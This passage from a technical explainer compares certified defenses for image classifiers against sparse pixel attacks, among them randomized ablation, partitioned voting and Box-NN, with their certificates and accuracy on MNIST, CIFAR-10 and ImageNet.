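Each copy must keep enough pixels for the network to recognize the digit often enough to produce a large majority, but few enough that most copies contain no altered pixel. The best compromise on MNIST is 40 or 45 pixels, about 6% of the image.

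Color images lose more accuracy. On CIFAR-10, keeping 75 of the 1,024 pixels gave a median certificate of 7 pixels and a clean accuracy of 78.3%, compared with 93.0% for an ordinary classifier of the same type. On ImageNet, keeping 1,000 of 50,176 pixels gave a median certificate of 16 pixels and a clean accuracy of 61.0%, compared with 76.2%. The ImageNet test used 400 photographs, and among those certified for the correct label, the median certificate was 33 pixels.

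Marking the missing pixels clearly helps. Lee and colleagues' scheme, developed at about the same time, replaces them with random colors, so the classifier can't tell which pixels are genuine. Its median certificates were 4 pixels on MNIST and 1 on ImageNet. Levine and Feizi also tried filling the gaps with the dataset's average color, which reduced their MNIST certificate only from 8 pixels to 7, since few genuine pixels have exactly that color.

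The Pointwise Attack had to change a median of 31 pixels to defeat the MNIST version, compared with 9 for an ordinary network. The smallest successful attack on a typical image therefore changes between 9 and 31 pixels. The true maximum may be lower than 31 because the Pointwise Attack is fairly weak. Beliaev and colleagues wanted to test ablation further, but running this attack on a single image took 35 hours.

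Levine and Feizi's proof holds for certified images whatever values the altered pixels take, because it relies only on copies that contain none of those pixels. Beliaev and colleagues' 2022 paper describes ablation as ineffective when altered pixels can go far outside the normal range, which can't be right for certified images. They say they could not test this.

### Larger certificates

The rule that a label must keep more than half the votes is stricter than necessary when there are many classes, because a label wins as long as it stays ahead of the runner-up. In the worst case, the attack takes a share $\Delta$ of the votes from the leader and gives it to the runner-up, so the leader is safe if its lead is more than $2\Delta$. Suppose the leader has 85% of the votes and no other label has more than 5%. With $\Delta=0.38$, the leader keeps at least 47% and the runner-up gets at most 43%.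 The image is therefore certified, even though the leader could fall below half the votes.

Levine and Feizi state both rules but use the stricter one in their experiments. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses the lead over the runner-up and proves that nobody can certify more pixels from the vote shares alone. With any larger budget, an attacker could change the label or force a tie for some classifier with the same vote shares. To certify more pixels, a defender has to know more about the classifier or vote in another way.

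Jia and colleagues also round the vote shares to values that are possible with a finite number of copies, but with $4\times10^{73}$ copies, this can hardly matter. Larger certificates are more likely to come from the runner-up rule and from sampling up to 100,000 copies. Jia and colleagues also extend the proof to show when a label stays among the top few predictions. On ImageNet, they certified that the correct label would stay in the top three for 69.2% of images when an attacker could change five pixels.

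Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, remove the randomness, so their guarantee is certain. They assign each pixel to exactly one group and train one small network on each group. Altering a pixel can therefore change only one vote. If 45 networks vote for "7" and 10 for "1", the lead is 35. Each changed vote reduces the lead by at most two, so "7" still wins after any 17 pixels change. The guarantee also holds if the attacker tampers with the same pixels in the training data.

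Their MNIST system uses 60 networks, each of which takes about 13 pixels as input. Each network's pixels are spread evenly across the image, which works better than choosing them at random. It also helps to add a second round of voting, where every network votes for whichever of the two leading labels it scores higher, so networks that first chose another label still count.

*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) introduces Box-NN, a classifier that doesn't discard pixels or vote. It learns a set of "boxes", each with a label and a range of allowed values for every pixel. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their allowed ranges, and the image gets the label of the nearest box. Changing one pixel changes each distance by at most one, so it reduces the nearest box's lead by at most two.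 If the nearest "7" box is 20 pixels away and the nearest box with another label is 47 away, the lead is 27, and changing 13 pixels can reduce it by at most 26, so the label stays "7".

The table lists the median certificate in pixels, with clean accuracy in parentheses where the papers report it. The figures for Jia and colleagues come from Hammoudeh and Lowd's tests.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
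|---|---|---|
| Levine and Feizi | 8 (96.7%) | 7 (78.3%) |
| Jia and colleagues | 10 (93.1%) | 10 (64.7%) |
| Hammoudeh and Lowd | 12 (87.2%) | 13 (62.4%) |
| Pal and colleagues | 13 | – |

On Fashion-MNIST, Box-NN reached 22 pixels, compared with 16 for ablation. Pal and colleagues report that the boxes are hard to train on more complicated datasets. A limited search of papers up to 2026 found no larger median certificate for MNIST.

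MNIST certificates may not be able to get much larger, because changing about 25 pixels can turn one digit into another, as Jacobsen and colleagues showed. If two images differ in 25 pixels and show different digits, a classifier that labels both correctly can't have a 13-pixel certificate on each, because some image lies within 13 pixels of both and would need two labels.

Certificates for scattered pixels are also weaker than necessary when the attacker can change only one compact patch. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) explains that ordinary ablation treats a patch as if its pixels could be anywhere, and presents a method that uses the patch's known shape. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's comparison on CIFAR-10, this patch method certified 57.7% of images against a 5 × 5 patch, while theirs certified 41.0%. But for 24-pixel rectangles, the patch method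 certified from 0% to 72.7% depending on the rectangle's shape, while theirs certified 41.6% for any arrangement of 24 pixels.

### Why a vote gives a proof and reconstruction did not

ME-Net also deletes random pixels, but its most robust setting keeps about half of them. If an attacker alters ten pixels, nearly every copy will contain at least one altered pixel, so a vote over the copies would give no guarantee. Ablation keeps so few pixels that most copies contain no altered ones.

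Levine and Feizi's proof holds for any classifier that uses only the kept pixels, including one that first fills in the missing ones. A defender could therefore make many copies of an image, delete 94% of the pixels in each, reconstruct and classify each copy, and take a vote. The same formula would apply, although a reconstruction from so few pixels might not help the classifier.

The theorem for the sparse Fourier defense bounds only the error in the recovered image, so the classifier's label could still change. The proof for ablation covers the label itself. It assumes that the attacker controls the label of every copy with an altered pixel, so it holds no matter how badly the classifier handles those copies. It also holds if the attacker has gradients, knows the classifier's weights or invents a new attack.

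### What the proof costs

Classifying 10,000 copies takes 10,000 network runs instead of one. Hammoudeh and Lowd needed 5.4 seconds on a desktop graphics processor to certify a CIFAR-10 image using 100,000 copies. Their own method took 0.007 seconds because it runs only 115 small networks, but training those networks took about ten times as long as training one network for ablation.

The loss of accuracy is harder to avoid, because each vote has to come from a small part of the image. On CIFAR-10, Hammoudeh and Lowd's method had a clean accuracy of 75.0% at a median certificate of 10 pixels. Raising the median certificate to 13 pixels reduced clean accuracy to 62.4%, so the system mislabeled more than a third of unattacked images.

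Zhong and Liu's classifier, trained against Sparse-PGD, kept 61.7% accuracy with 20 changed pixels but has no certificate. Hammoudeh and Lowd could certify only 41.6% of CIFAR-10 images, for a slightly larger budget of 24 pixels. A better attack could still lower the 61.7%, while the 41.6% holds against any attack within the 24-pixel budget.
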